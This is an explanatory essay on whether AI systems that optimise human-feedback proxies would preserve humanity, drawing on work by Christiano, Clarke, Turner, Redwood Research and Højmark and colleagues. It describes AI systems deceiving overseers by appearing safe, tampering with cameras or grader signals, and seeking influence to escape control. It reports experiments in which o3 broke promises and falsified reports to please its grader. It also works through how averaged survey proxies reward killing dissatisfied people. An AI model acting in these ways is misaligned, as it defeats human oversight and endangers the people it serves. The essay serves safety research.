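# Whether an AI that optimises human feedback needs humans to stay alive

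## Proxies, human feedback and the difference between curtailment and extinction

Developers train many AI systems by scoring what the systems do and adjusting them to raise the scores. Very often the scores come from people, who rate an answer, click on a video or fill in a survey. Researchers in AI safety, which studies how to prevent serious harm from AI, have worried for years that a capable enough system would find ways of raising its score that nobody wanted, and that people could lose control of their future to such systems. The damage may have a limit, because if the score has to come from living people, a system that pursues it seems to have a reason to keep some of them alive, whatever else it takes from them. To judge that idea, we need to understand how people's opinions become scores and how bad an outcome can be even if humanity survives.

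### How a rating becomes a reward

A proxy is a measurable stand-in that a system optimises in place of what people want. Institutions used proxies long before computers existed. For example, inspectors judge a school by its exam results because they cannot measure an education. Machine learning, the technique behind almost all current AI, relies on proxies even more. It works by trying many things and doing more of whatever scores well, and a developer running millions of trials needs a score that is quick and inexpensive to obtain.

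In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a program gives the action a number called the reward, and a training algorithm slightly adjusts the system's internal settings to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. After enough rounds, the system reliably acts in ways that get high rewards. The calculation does not include the developers' reasons for choosing the reward.

Developers use human feedback when nobody can write a formula for the reward, as with the helpfulness of an answer. They show people samples of the system's behaviour and ask them to score each one or pick the better of two. Because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, developers commonly train a second model to predict the scores people would give, then train the main system on those predictions. The main system's reward therefore often comes from the second model instead of directly from a person.

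An AI assistant might optimise for positive feedback from its operator, when the operator wanted help achieving their goals. A system that advises a government might optimise for reported life satisfaction, when the point was for people to live good lives. A system that runs a police force might minimise the number of reported crimes, when the point was to prevent crime. These are all human-grounded proxies, meaning that they are measured through people's ratings, survey answers, behaviour or bodily signals. Wealth on paper is a different kind of proxy, because a ledger can record it without anyone's opinion.

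A measurement channel is the chain that leads from the state of the world, through a person and an instrument, to a recorded number. For reported crime, a burglary takes place, the victim notices and reports it, an officer decides how to write it up, and it is counted in a table at headquarters. The figure in the table would fall if there were fewer burglaries, but also if a longer report form led to fewer reports. Lengthening the form is tampering, because it changes the number by interfering with the channel and leaves the burglaries as they were.

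Police crime statistics show how a proxy can diverge from what it is meant to measure. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and police activity. Its figures affect officers' promotion and pay. Cities became much safer at first, but officers then began to leave crimes unrecorded or misreport them. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they may be inaccurate, but if they are roughly right, about half of the recorded fall in crime did not happen.

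### A slow loss of control

Clarke wrote the essay to clarify a story that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had told a year earlier in "What failure looks like" (2019). Christiano doubted the stock image of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious machine surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, and Part I of his essay describes a failure that involves no such machine.

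It starts by contrasting persuading Bob to vote for Alice with helping him figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Someone trying to persuade Bob can test one pitch after another and keep what works. Helping him is much harder to do by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Companies and governments already favour goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning would increase the advantage of these goals over others, because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies for any goal that can be scored.

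People build proxies for what they care about and hand the work to systems that learn by trial and error to optimise those proxies. For a while this goes well, and people really do get richer. When they notice that a proxy has gone wrong, they improve it and add rules against the worst abuses. As the arrangement becomes more complex, these repairs grow too hard for human reasoning, so people hand them over to systems trained the same way, on something measurable. Eventually the combined pressure of millions of optimisers works against any large attempt at reform. By then the proxies no longer match what people want, and people have lost the power to correct them.

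Christiano doubts that everyone would ever agree that things had gone wrong. Educated people could argue in good faith about whether the machines' implicit aims were much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A state that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Official figures would not settle the argument because, as Clarke points out, the systems would be optimising reported security, health statistics, life satisfaction and GDP, so all of these would look excellent. Christiano calls this ending "going out with a whimper". In Part II, his "bang", systems that became influence-seeking during training behave well for as long as that is useful to them, and human control then collapses quickly.

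*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to treating Part I as a serious worry, though it doesn't present any of them as decisive. One natural doubt is that people and organisations also chase easy measures, and that a general intelligence ought to be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano accepts that AI need not be biased towards measurable goals. His claim is a forecast about existing machine learning, which is easier to defend than the stronger claim that any AI must have this bias.

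### Why survival can still be a catastrophe

The literature on existential risk can count a world steered by machines as a disaster even if people live in it comfortably. The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom compares this with what can happen to one person, for whom both death and a lifetime in prison count as terminal. The curtailment must be permanent, so a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

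*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form, with little or no value.

Extinction is the death of all humans, with no descendants. Curtailment is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential while humans survive. The definition of extinction mentions descendants because gradual change into another species would not be a disaster in itself. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that his focus on humanity does not exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves goes further in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), where she says that even replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view,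 provided that the AI is both intelligent and sentient. That is a judgement about the value of the future, and it would not help the people the AI replaced.

Greaves also offers a way to say how large a loss must be. She takes premature extinction as the benchmark and counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad or worse. Let V be the value of the future, E its expected value (the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability), C the event in question, and X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

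E(V) − E(V given C) > α × (E(V) − E(V given X))

where α is some large fraction. Greaves thinks 90% a possible choice and 50% also reasonable. Put the expected value of the future at 100 and that of extinction at 0. With α at 50%, an event qualifies once it pushes expected value below 50; with α at 90%, it has to push it below 10.

Greaves tests definitions of this kind with two invented cases that are also relevant to Part I. In the first, a world dictatorship has about a 1% chance of being overthrown. This still counts as a catastrophe because such a small chance restores little of the expected value, so a lock-in doesn't have to be completely secure. In the second, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows, and everyone else still has good reason to hope. Greaves prefers to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and that people who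 found out later would only be learning of it. She therefore takes "given C" to mean what would follow if C happened, rather than what an observer would infer from learning that it had. By the same reasoning, humanity in Christiano's story could pass the point of no return in a year when every survey looked good.

All of this assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and Greaves notes that some views in population ethics do not clearly imply this. The benchmark also measures the whole future, and the people alive at the time are a tiny part of it. The difference between curtailment and extinction matters greatly to them, because they would lose freedom under curtailment but would die in an extinction.

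### What would make the loss permanent

On Clarke's reading, AI systems do not directly cause human extinction in Part I, so the story is an existential catastrophe in its own right only if it involves lock-in, where humanity gets stuck on a worse path and cannot leave it. He proposes five mechanisms: short-term incentives that defeat collective action, capture of regulators by those who profit, ambiguity about whether anything is wrong, dependence on the systems and loss of the skills to replace them, and the systems opposing any attempt to take influence back. He says the first three explain why people would delay, and the other two explain why delay could become permanent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, also put most weight on dependence and opposition.

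Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made each tribe better off, and tribes that failed to get guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars, so no chief could easily refuse to trade. Around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and confiscation and war followed. By 1872 the Māori had lost much of their say over the country's future. The case shows a people losing control through steps that each looked sensible. Clarke calls such precedents "far from decisive" and suggests looking for cases where the mechanisms failed to produce lock-in, which would be the fairer test.

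He is just as unsure how bad the locked-in world would be, and sketches four possibilities:

- Humans become vastly less powerful than the AIs and slowly go extinct, much as insect species do now.
- Disease and ageing are gone, but people have no real freedom or understanding of the world and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
- Life is better than today, yet human values are only one force among many, and humanity can use just 1% of the resources in the universe that it might have reached.
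- People corrected the proxies along the way, the proxies capture much of what they value, and life is much better than today, though some of those resources still go unused.

Clarke thinks Christiano had the world with the 1% share in mind, but says he cannot see why it would be the most likely. If value grows in proportion to resources, that world has lost 99% of the possible value and counts as an existential catastrophe on either of Greaves's thresholds, even though its inhabitants live better than anyone does now. The world with the corrected proxies may not count as an existential catastrophe. Only the slow extinction goes beyond curtailment, and it does not require an attack on anyone.

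A serious objection to these mechanisms is that they may not lock anything in without power-seeking AI. A power-seeking system gathers resources and influence, and resists correction, because doing so helps it achieve whatever goal it has. Without such systems, bad incentives and honest confusion look like ordinary political problems, with no obvious reason to last for centuries. Regulatory capture is a worry more about AI's owners than about its goals. Dependence makes it hard to give up AI, but people who depend on a system can still repair it. For example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. The remaining mechanism, opposition by the AI systems, is itself power-seeking.

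The weak point of this objection is its assumption that people stay able to find and fix faults, which Part I denies. A society could fail to repair its machines through incompetence, even if the machines did not resist. Still, Christiano himself regards misaligned power-seeking as the main thing that would lock the problem in, and incompetence seems a weaker explanation for a loss that must be permanent.

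If he is right, the outcome depends on systems that could defeat every attempt to correct them, and such systems could presumably manage without humanity unless something in their objective required people. Solving a mathematical problem plainly does not, because a proof is correct whether or not anyone is left to read it. In one of Bostrom's examples, a superintelligence told to solve such a problem turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. An operator's approval and reported life satisfaction seem to need somebody to give them, but reported crime would reach zero, its best possible value, if nobody were left to report it. It is therefore unclear whether basing an objective on a measure taken from people would limit the outcome to curtailment rather than extinction.

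## The argument that optimising human feedback keeps people alive

There are two arguments that an AI trained on human feedback would let people live, and they are easy to confuse because both depend on people's opinions. The argument from need is that the AI would keep people alive because without them it would have no feedback to optimise. The argument from disapproval is that the AI would avoid killing people because human judges would rate that badly.

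Suppose a system runs a country's hospitals and optimises patients' reported satisfaction, and one of its possible plans would kill everyone in the country next year. According to the argument from need, the system rejects the plan because nobody would be left to fill in the survey. According to the argument from disapproval, it rejects the plan because the people who review its plans today would be horrified. Either reason can fail without the other. If the system could fill in the surveys itself, it would no longer need the patients, but today's reviewers would still object to killing them. If it could hide the deaths from its reviewers, it would escape their disapproval but still lack survey answers.

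### The argument from need

Published work mostly leaves the argument from need implicit. Clarke comes close to making it. He reads Part I of Christiano's story as not involving direct extinction, and some of the proxies he lists depend on people's reports, but he never argues that the systems would spare people to keep those reports coming.

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that humans could realistically survive a superintelligent AI devoted to a single task only as its caretakers. Such an AI would need people for their work rather than their answers, and a machine could replace them as soon as it did the job better. An AI that needs human answers to a survey seems to have a more lasting reason to keep people alive, because a machine's answer is not a human answer, however good it is.

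Stated in full, the argument from need has five premises:

1. The system pursues the proxy that developers trained it on.
2. The proxy's value depends on reports from people who are alive at the time.
3. Nothing else gives as good a reading more cheaply.
4. The system foresees that deaths would lower the reading, and it can prevent them.
5. Premises 1 to 4 keep holding as systems change.

If all five are true, the system has a reason to keep some people alive and the means to do it, so humanity survives.

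Premise 2 rules out proxies such as reported crime, which would be zero in an empty city. Premise 3 is needed because an optimiser takes the easiest route to a good reading, and forging a survey may be easier than keeping a population alive. Premise 4 is about competence, since a system could wipe out its respondents by accident if it did not realise that a chemical was poisonous, and even a system that understood such dangers might be unable to stop a war or a pandemic. Premise 5 is needed because extinction has to be avoided permanently, while developers keep replacing their systems and changing what those systems optimise.

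The argument depends on all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one compound. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is only about 59%. The remaining 41% is the chance that this particular reason for people's survival fails, not the chance of extinction, since people might survive for other reasons.

Even if the argument from need succeeds, it shows only that the outcome would be curtailment rather than extinction. It gives the system no reason to leave people free, and their freedom could get in its way, because people who make their own choices are harder to keep satisfied. It does not guarantee welfare, because a drugged or deceived patient can report being perfectly satisfied. It also does not settle how many people live, since an average rating can come from a small panel. One of the four worlds that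 Clarke sketched, in which people spend their lives in addictive virtual realities, would meet all five premises if those people kept giving high ratings.

### The argument from disapproval

Christiano gave the argument from disapproval in 2019, in comments beneath "What failure looks like". A reader had complained that the essay misled people into picturing a future without robot armies, when machines that took control would surely also control the means of force. Christiano agreed about Part II, where some systems seek influence for its own sake. For Part I, where the only problem is that people cannot specify the right goals, he thought developers could probably build systems that really avoid killing people.

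In his example, the system predicts what a video of a plan's results would look like. People rate such videos as acceptable or unacceptable, and the system learns to choose plans whose videos they would accept. It would avoid a plan that filled the streets with bodies, because people would give that video a terrible rating. Nobody has to be alive after the plan for this to work, because people judge the results before anyone carries out the plan.

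This also protects people when a system's objective doesn't require them. The argument from need doesn't apply to a police system that minimises reported crime, because that system doesn't need people to stay alive. But if it chose only among plans with acceptable videos, it would have to leave people alive.

Christiano did not think this would save humanity's future. Anyone can see whether robots are killing people, but recognising that people have lost control of their economy and government may require understanding facts too complicated for any human. He wrote that by the time things had gone badly wrong, "those videos still look fine". He concluded that people should worry about an AI killing everyone only if training had given it a goal other than the one its developers specified.

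He expected that people would most likely solve enough of the problem to avoid catastrophe altogether. If they failed, he thought they would typically still have prevented the most blatant disasters, including killing, for what the AI systems would experience as a long time. He expected this protection to break down eventually, and AI progress to be so fast by then that a robot takeover might follow within about a year of calendar time. Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected that a system could tamper with the camera instead of changing its plans.

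A system may also behave well only because its judges can still punish it. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* imagines a company, Magma, training a model named Alex. Alex understands how its training works and how its designers think. While humans are in control, Alex can get the most reward by deliberately appearing safe at all times. If the humans lost control, bad ratings would no longer deter Alex unless it had come to care about the ratings themselves or the people who gave them.

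### Whether training gives a system the intended goal

Researchers divide the problem of giving an AI the right goal into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that captures what people want, and inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues that objective. The argument from need assumes an odd combination in which outer alignment fails but inner alignment succeeds. Developers choose a flawed proxy for what people want, and training produces a system that pursues that proxy.

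Training can easily instil a different goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right instead. The coin was at the right-hand end of the level during training, so an agent that wanted to go right would earn the same reward as one that wanted the coin.

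Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should generally expect goals to differ from reward in this way. He uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. He doubts that reinforcement learning normally produces such agents, because the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever processing led to the rewarded action, and that processing need not have involved any thought of reward.

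Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At each press, the robot's network is processing rubbish, bins and arm movements, so training strengthens habits involving those things. Later the robot learns that the button delivers the reward. Turner asks why it would then seize the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin, so a robot that had come to care about clearing up rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone.

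Turner disputes the argument that training should produce systems that aim at high reward because it selects for high reward. He points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people do not organise their lives around having as many descendants as possible. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as it favours one that seeks reward.

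Certain algorithms have been proven to end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner points out that the proofs rely on conditions real learning does not meet. Under those conditions, a learner would be certain to cross the world for a highly rewarding drug it had never tried. An AI that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so no sensible learner explores that thoroughly.

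Turner allows one clear exception, AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises reward by definition. He writes that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" (wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal), unless its reward is something like a constant. He considers this irrelevant to real systems, but it shows that premise 1 is ambiguous. "Pursuing the proxy" could mean pursuing a number in a computer's memory or pursuing the approval of living people, and only an AI that pursues people's approval has a lasting reason to keep them alive.

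If Turner is right, premise 1 is usually false, and people's survival depends on which of the things that accompanied reward in training the system came to value. A customer-service assistant trained on ratings might come to value being thanked by people, and so need them. It might equally come to value closing support tickets, which it could open and close by itself forever. We cannot tell which it would value just from knowing that the ratings came from humans.

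Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without having the agent plan ahead using a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, records a disagreement with the writer Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's view is most convincing for systems that predict the reward of each possible plan and pick the plan with the highest prediction, since they are designed to maximise predicted reward.

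Language models are a harder case, and Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed them. Before reinforcement learning begins, they learn from text that includes discussion of AI systems that chase reward. A language model may therefore start with thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, which the robot in Turner's example did not have. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He also warns against treating every exploited loophole as proof of reward optimisation. A model that writes the expected answers into a program to pass a test may not have the score itself as its goal.

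### Evidence from models that follow their graders

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model pursues reward, because a model that does will act like one that aims to help whenever helping scores well. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues, of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers.

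They trained two copies of a model, each on its own set of thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. In one set, the grader rewarded one style of code while users preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then wrote code in the style it believed the grader rewarded, its belief about the grader must have outweighed its belief about users. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

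Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right target, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this to weak training and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

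They then tested o3, an OpenAI model, at four stages of reinforcement learning that was meant to raise its capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or against an invented EU law, the model's preferences changed much less during training. Training seems to have made the model more attentive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

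In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
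|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief moved the early model by 16 percentage points and the late model by 78. A second test, of whether the model would falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined models that other researchers had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. This training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

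This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care what its grader rewards, because when the researchers changed the models' beliefs, the behaviour changed to match. But it comes from a single training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The o3 versions had no safety training, so we cannot infer from the percentages how often a released model would break a promise.

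The result supports premise 1 in the sense that a model can come to pursue the source of its score, but it is less reassuring about people's survival than it might seem. The grader in these experiments was an automated process that scored code, and the late model followed it against the wishes of living people. A system that cared about such a grader would need it to keep running, which does not require anyone to be alive.

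The test also cannot show why a model seeks the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a terminal reward-seeker, which seeks approval for its own sake, from an instrumental one, which seeks it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Both behave the same way while a grader is watching. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to satisfy graders who can no longer affect its other goal, so it would keep people for their ratings only until it had escaped their control. The argument from need therefore requires a terminal reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues note that the approval a reward-seeker tracks is "undefined" when no grader is present, so it is unclear whether even a terminal reward-seeker would try to bring a grader back.

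Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that could all do about as well as possible in training, so good scores cannot show which one an AI has. Fitness-seekers want to be selected by training, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward. Schemers have some other long-term goal and score well as a means to it. Kludges are patchworks of narrower motives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. Redwood Research warns that if developers noticed a reward-seeker and tried to train the tendency away, they could end up with a schemer that is harder to detect. That AI would lack the motive on which the argument from need depends.

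### How far ahead the system looks

Even an AI that sincerely wanted good ratings might want them only for a short time. The standard reward-seeker in *Fitness-Seekers* cares about the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share one reward. An episode could be a single programming task, or it could be an entire deployment. Another kind of fitness-seeker cares about the return on its current action, which is the sum

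G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half of one per cent of its full value. Deaths that far ahead would hardly affect the total.

Suppose people's reported satisfaction adds up to 8 points a year. A risky programme would raise it to 10, with a 30% chance of killing everyone at the end of the first year. Over a hundred years, the total is 800 points without the programme and an average of 703 with it, so an optimiser that counts all hundred years rejects the programme and keeps people safe. An optimiser that counts only the first year chooses the programme, because it gives 10 points that year instead of 8.

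Short horizons also make a system less dangerous. Redwood Research argues that an AI that cares only about a brief episode has too little time to take over, unless it colludes with copies of itself in other episodes. The systems with the least reason to protect people may therefore also be the least likely to threaten them on purpose. But commercial pressure may favour longer horizons. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who commented on Clarke's essay, argues that long-term planning on open-ended problems is so useful economically and militarily that people will build systems capable of it. She expects those systems to destroy everything humans value in the long run. A system with a long horizon would have more reason to preserve the people it needed, but also more time to find a way to do without them.

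### Hobson's objection

Donald Hobson, another commenter on Clarke's essay, thinks that optimising anything easy to measure is very unlikely to keep humans alive. In his view, humans exist only in very particular arrangements of the world, and with powerful AI in charge, such an arrangement lasts only "if an AI is optimising for it". Most goals, pursued hard enough, would lead to a world quite unlike the present one. A superintelligent stock trader might fill the universe with microscopic stock markets, and a weather forecaster might freeze the Earth to make it perfectly predictable. Nothing people could offer such machines would be more useful to them than the atoms in people's bodies.

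Hobson later added that he was describing the end state, and that people might live on for decades while things went wrong. His objection therefore fits a long period like the one in Part I. It also fits Christiano's claim that systems could avoid killing people for a while, because Christiano expected that protection to fail eventually.

Hobson says that humans survive only when something optimises for their existence. A natural reply is that an AI optimising a human-grounded proxy may do this. His stock trader and weather forecaster pursue measures that don't refer to people, but a system that optimises life satisfaction reported by living humans would have to include living humans in its best possible world. Developers who chose such a proxy might therefore have met Hobson's condition by accident.

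Hobson's own examples show that keeping people alive may achieve little. He imagines an AI whose goal is to cure cancer and which kills everyone so that nobody can get it, and a marketing AI that tries to fill every human brain with corporate slogans. The marketing AI keeps the brains but rewires them until their owners are drooling and helpless. He adds that "human" is hard to define well, and an optimiser would preserve only what counted as human by its measure.

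## How many people a measure needs, and what counts as a person

Whom a proxy protects depends on how it combines many people's answers into one number and how it tests whether an answer came from a person. Developers may settle both in a few lines of code, for reasons unrelated to anyone's survival.

### What happens to the number when people die

Suppose five people rate their lives 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. A developer could summarise these scores in any of the five ways below, where a score under 6 counts as a complaint.

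| Who is left | Sum | Mean | Share scoring 7 or more | Lowest score | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 30 | 6 | 40% | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone except the two lowest | 21 | 7 | 67% | 6 | 0 |
| Only the top scorer | 8 | 8 | 100% | 8 | 0 |
| No one | 0 | undefined | undefined | undefined | 0 |

Although nobody in the table becomes happier when the two lowest scorers disappear, four of the five measures improve and only the sum gets worse.

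If an AI maximised the sum of people's scores, every death would lower its total and every birth would raise it, as long as people's scores were above zero. It would support as many people as it could, even if they were barely satisfied, because a thousand people scoring 2 add up to 2,000 and a hundred scoring 9 to only 900. This protection depends on where the scale puts zero. If the developer subtracted 5 from every answer, so that a middling life counted as 0, the same five people would score −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 5. Removing the least satisfied person would then raise the sum to 6.

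The mean rewards the removal of anyone below average. If a group of n people has a mean of m, removing someone who scores s changes the mean by

(m − s) / (n − 1)

which is positive whenever s is less than m. Removing the person who scores 4 raises the mean from 6 to 6.5. The person who scores 6 used to be exactly average and is now below average, so removing them would raise the mean again. An optimiser that continued in this way would stop only when everyone left had the same score.

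An AI can also raise a mean without killing anyone. Raising all five people's scores to 8 gives a mean of 8, and so does leaving only the top scorer alive. An AI that cared only about the mean would choose whichever was easier to bring about. Optimising an average is therefore most dangerous to people who are hard to satisfy.

The lowest score gives people even less protection. Removing someone from a group can never lower its minimum, so no death makes this measure worse until the last person dies. The share scoring 7 or more gives the system a reason to protect the people who score that high, because losing one of them lowers the share as long as someone scoring below 7 remains. It gives the system no reason to protect anyone else.

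A count of harms falls to zero when nobody is left to suffer them. This is why Hobson's cancer-curing AI kills everyone, and a system that minimised complaints or hospital admissions would have the same incentive. Dividing by the population helps only a little, because the number of crimes per thousand people is undefined in an empty country but zero in a country with one person who commits no crimes.

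### What score to give the dead

With nobody left, the mean is zero divided by zero, so the program that calculates it needs a rule for that case. If it records a 0, extinction gives the worst possible reading, but if it keeps the last valid reading, extinction doesn't change the result. A programmer might choose either rule just to stop the software from crashing.

The same problem arises as soon as one person stops answering. Statisticians have several standard ways of handling missing data, and these have very different effects when the cause is death. Suppose the person who scores 4 dies:

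- Leaving them out gives a mean of 6.5.
- Filling the gap with the average of the other four also gives 6.5.
- Repeating their last answer gives 6, as before.
- Scoring them as 0 gives 5.2.

Only the last rule penalises this death. Repeating the last answer would allow a system to get everyone to answer 10 on one very good day and then let them die, and the mean would stay at 10 forever.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a penalty for death in an email to several discussion lists (Hibbard, 2006). He wanted human happiness to be the basic reward for superintelligent machines, and he challenged his critics to attack a strong version of the idea that met six conditions. Under one condition, the machine would value people after death "at the maximally unhappy value", so that it would have no motive to kill unhappy people. Under another, it would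 average people's happiness, or combine it in some similar way, so that it gained nothing simply by changing the number of people. He also wanted unhappiness to count more than happiness, so that the machine would focus on the people who were worst off.

These conditions remove the crudest motive for killing. They do not protect a person whose score is already the lowest possible, because death would not lower it further. They also conflict with each other if the dead still count. Five dead people at 0 and five living people at 8 have an average of 4. Adding five more living people at 8 raises the average to 5.3, so the machine can raise its score by increasing the population, which the averaging was supposed to prevent. The penalty also works only if deaths are recorded, so a machine that could hide a death would avoid the penalty.

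Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Hibbard was arguing with, dismissed the conditions as a group rather than discussing each one. Hibbard quotes him as saying that they amounted to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Yudkowsky's objection was about how a machine would learn to recognise happy people, which no choice of formula would resolve.

### The same arithmetic in population ethics

Philosophers have long argued about whether to judge outcomes by the sum of wellbeing or the average. On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, while on the average view it has the highest wellbeing per person. A standard objection to the average view is that it seems to favour painlessly killing everyone who is less happy than average.

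Defenders of the average view can reply that it should average whole lives, including those of people who have died. Suppose we score each year of a person's life and add up the scores. Someone who scores 4 a year and lives to 80 has a total of 320. Killing them at 40 reduces that to 160, and because they still count among the people who have lived, the average falls. Counting everyone who ever lived has an odd consequence, which the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Whether it is good to have a child then depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

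Another reply is that killing unhappy people would leave everyone else terrified and grieving, so the average would not rise. A third is that a theory about which outcomes are better does not by itself justify murder to produce those outcomes, because people have rights.

The reply about whole lives could carry over to a machine that maximises an average survey score if developers stored every person's answers and never deleted the dead from the calculation. Killing anyone with positive scores would then lower the average. But the machine would also have a reason to prevent the birth of anyone likely to have a below-average life, and a population without births dies out unless the machine can stop people from ageing. The reply about fear and grief fails if the machine can kill secretly or sedate the survivors. The reply about rights would help only if developers had built respect for rights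 into the machine, and then the average would no longer be its only objective.

The total view avoids the incentive to kill people whose lives are worth living, but Parfit showed that it ranks a large enough population with lives barely worth living above billions of people with excellent lives. He called this the "repugnant conclusion". The total view also permits, in principle, killing one person and creating a happier one. Similarly, a proxy that adds up scores gives a system a reason to keep the total high, but no reason to keep any particular person alive if it can use the same resources to make a higher-scoring replacement.

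### How few people a survey needs

Researchers usually measure life satisfaction by asking people about it. The Gallup World Poll, which supplies the country rankings in the World Happiness Report, asks people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them, and to say which step they feel they are on. Gallup typically interviews about 1,000 people aged 15 or over in each country, and more in some of the largest. Across roughly 140 countries, that is fewer than one in every 50,000 people alive.

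Such small samples are good enough because the precision of an average depends mainly on how many people answer, and hardly at all on how many people they represent. With a random sample, the margin of error is about

1.96 × s / √n

where s measures how much individual answers vary and n is the number of people asked. If s is 2, a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of about 0.12 points on the ladder. The same sample does nearly as well for a country of a billion as for a country of a million.

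Random sampling gives some protection to people who are never interviewed. If Gallup could ring anybody next year, a system optimising for a high score would have to satisfy people in general. But interviewers can choose only among people who are alive and within reach, so a system could raise its score by removing dissatisfied people before the sampling starts. The poll would still be accurate about the people who remained.

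Some surveys instead question the same panel of people repeatedly, and a system optimising such a survey would need only that panel. Suppose it kept 1,000 people healthy, surveyed them every year, and let everyone else die. About one person in eight million would survive. This would not count as extinction, and it would be curtailment if humanity never recovered, but for almost everyone alive it would be no better than extinction. An argument that a proxy rules out extinction can therefore be correct and still give an ordinary person little reason to expect to live.

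A system might want a panel that small if its objective were an average, because extra people would add nothing to the score and would take up land and energy that it could use for something else. It might keep some spares, because losing the whole panel would end the readings. But if each member had an independent 1% chance of dying in a given year, even ten members would almost certainly not all die in the same year. Fires and epidemics can kill many people at once, but the best defence against these is to keep small groups in separate places, which doesn't require billions of people.

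A panel can also survive for decades without keeping the species alive. A thousand people over sixty could provide excellent survey data for years but would have no more children. An old rule of thumb in conservation biology is that a population needs about 50 breeding members to limit inbreeding in the short term and about 500 to keep its genetic variety in the long term. A system that needed human answers for centuries would have to maintain a breeding population, stop its respondents from ageing, or find something else to answer for them.

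### Objects that pass the test

In 2001 Hibbard suggested that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Developers would then use this recognition as the source of reward in more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that things other than happy people would satisfy the detector. His examples, in an exchange that Hibbard (2003) quotes, were a euphoria drug and "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work well as long as it could not replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose if it tried.

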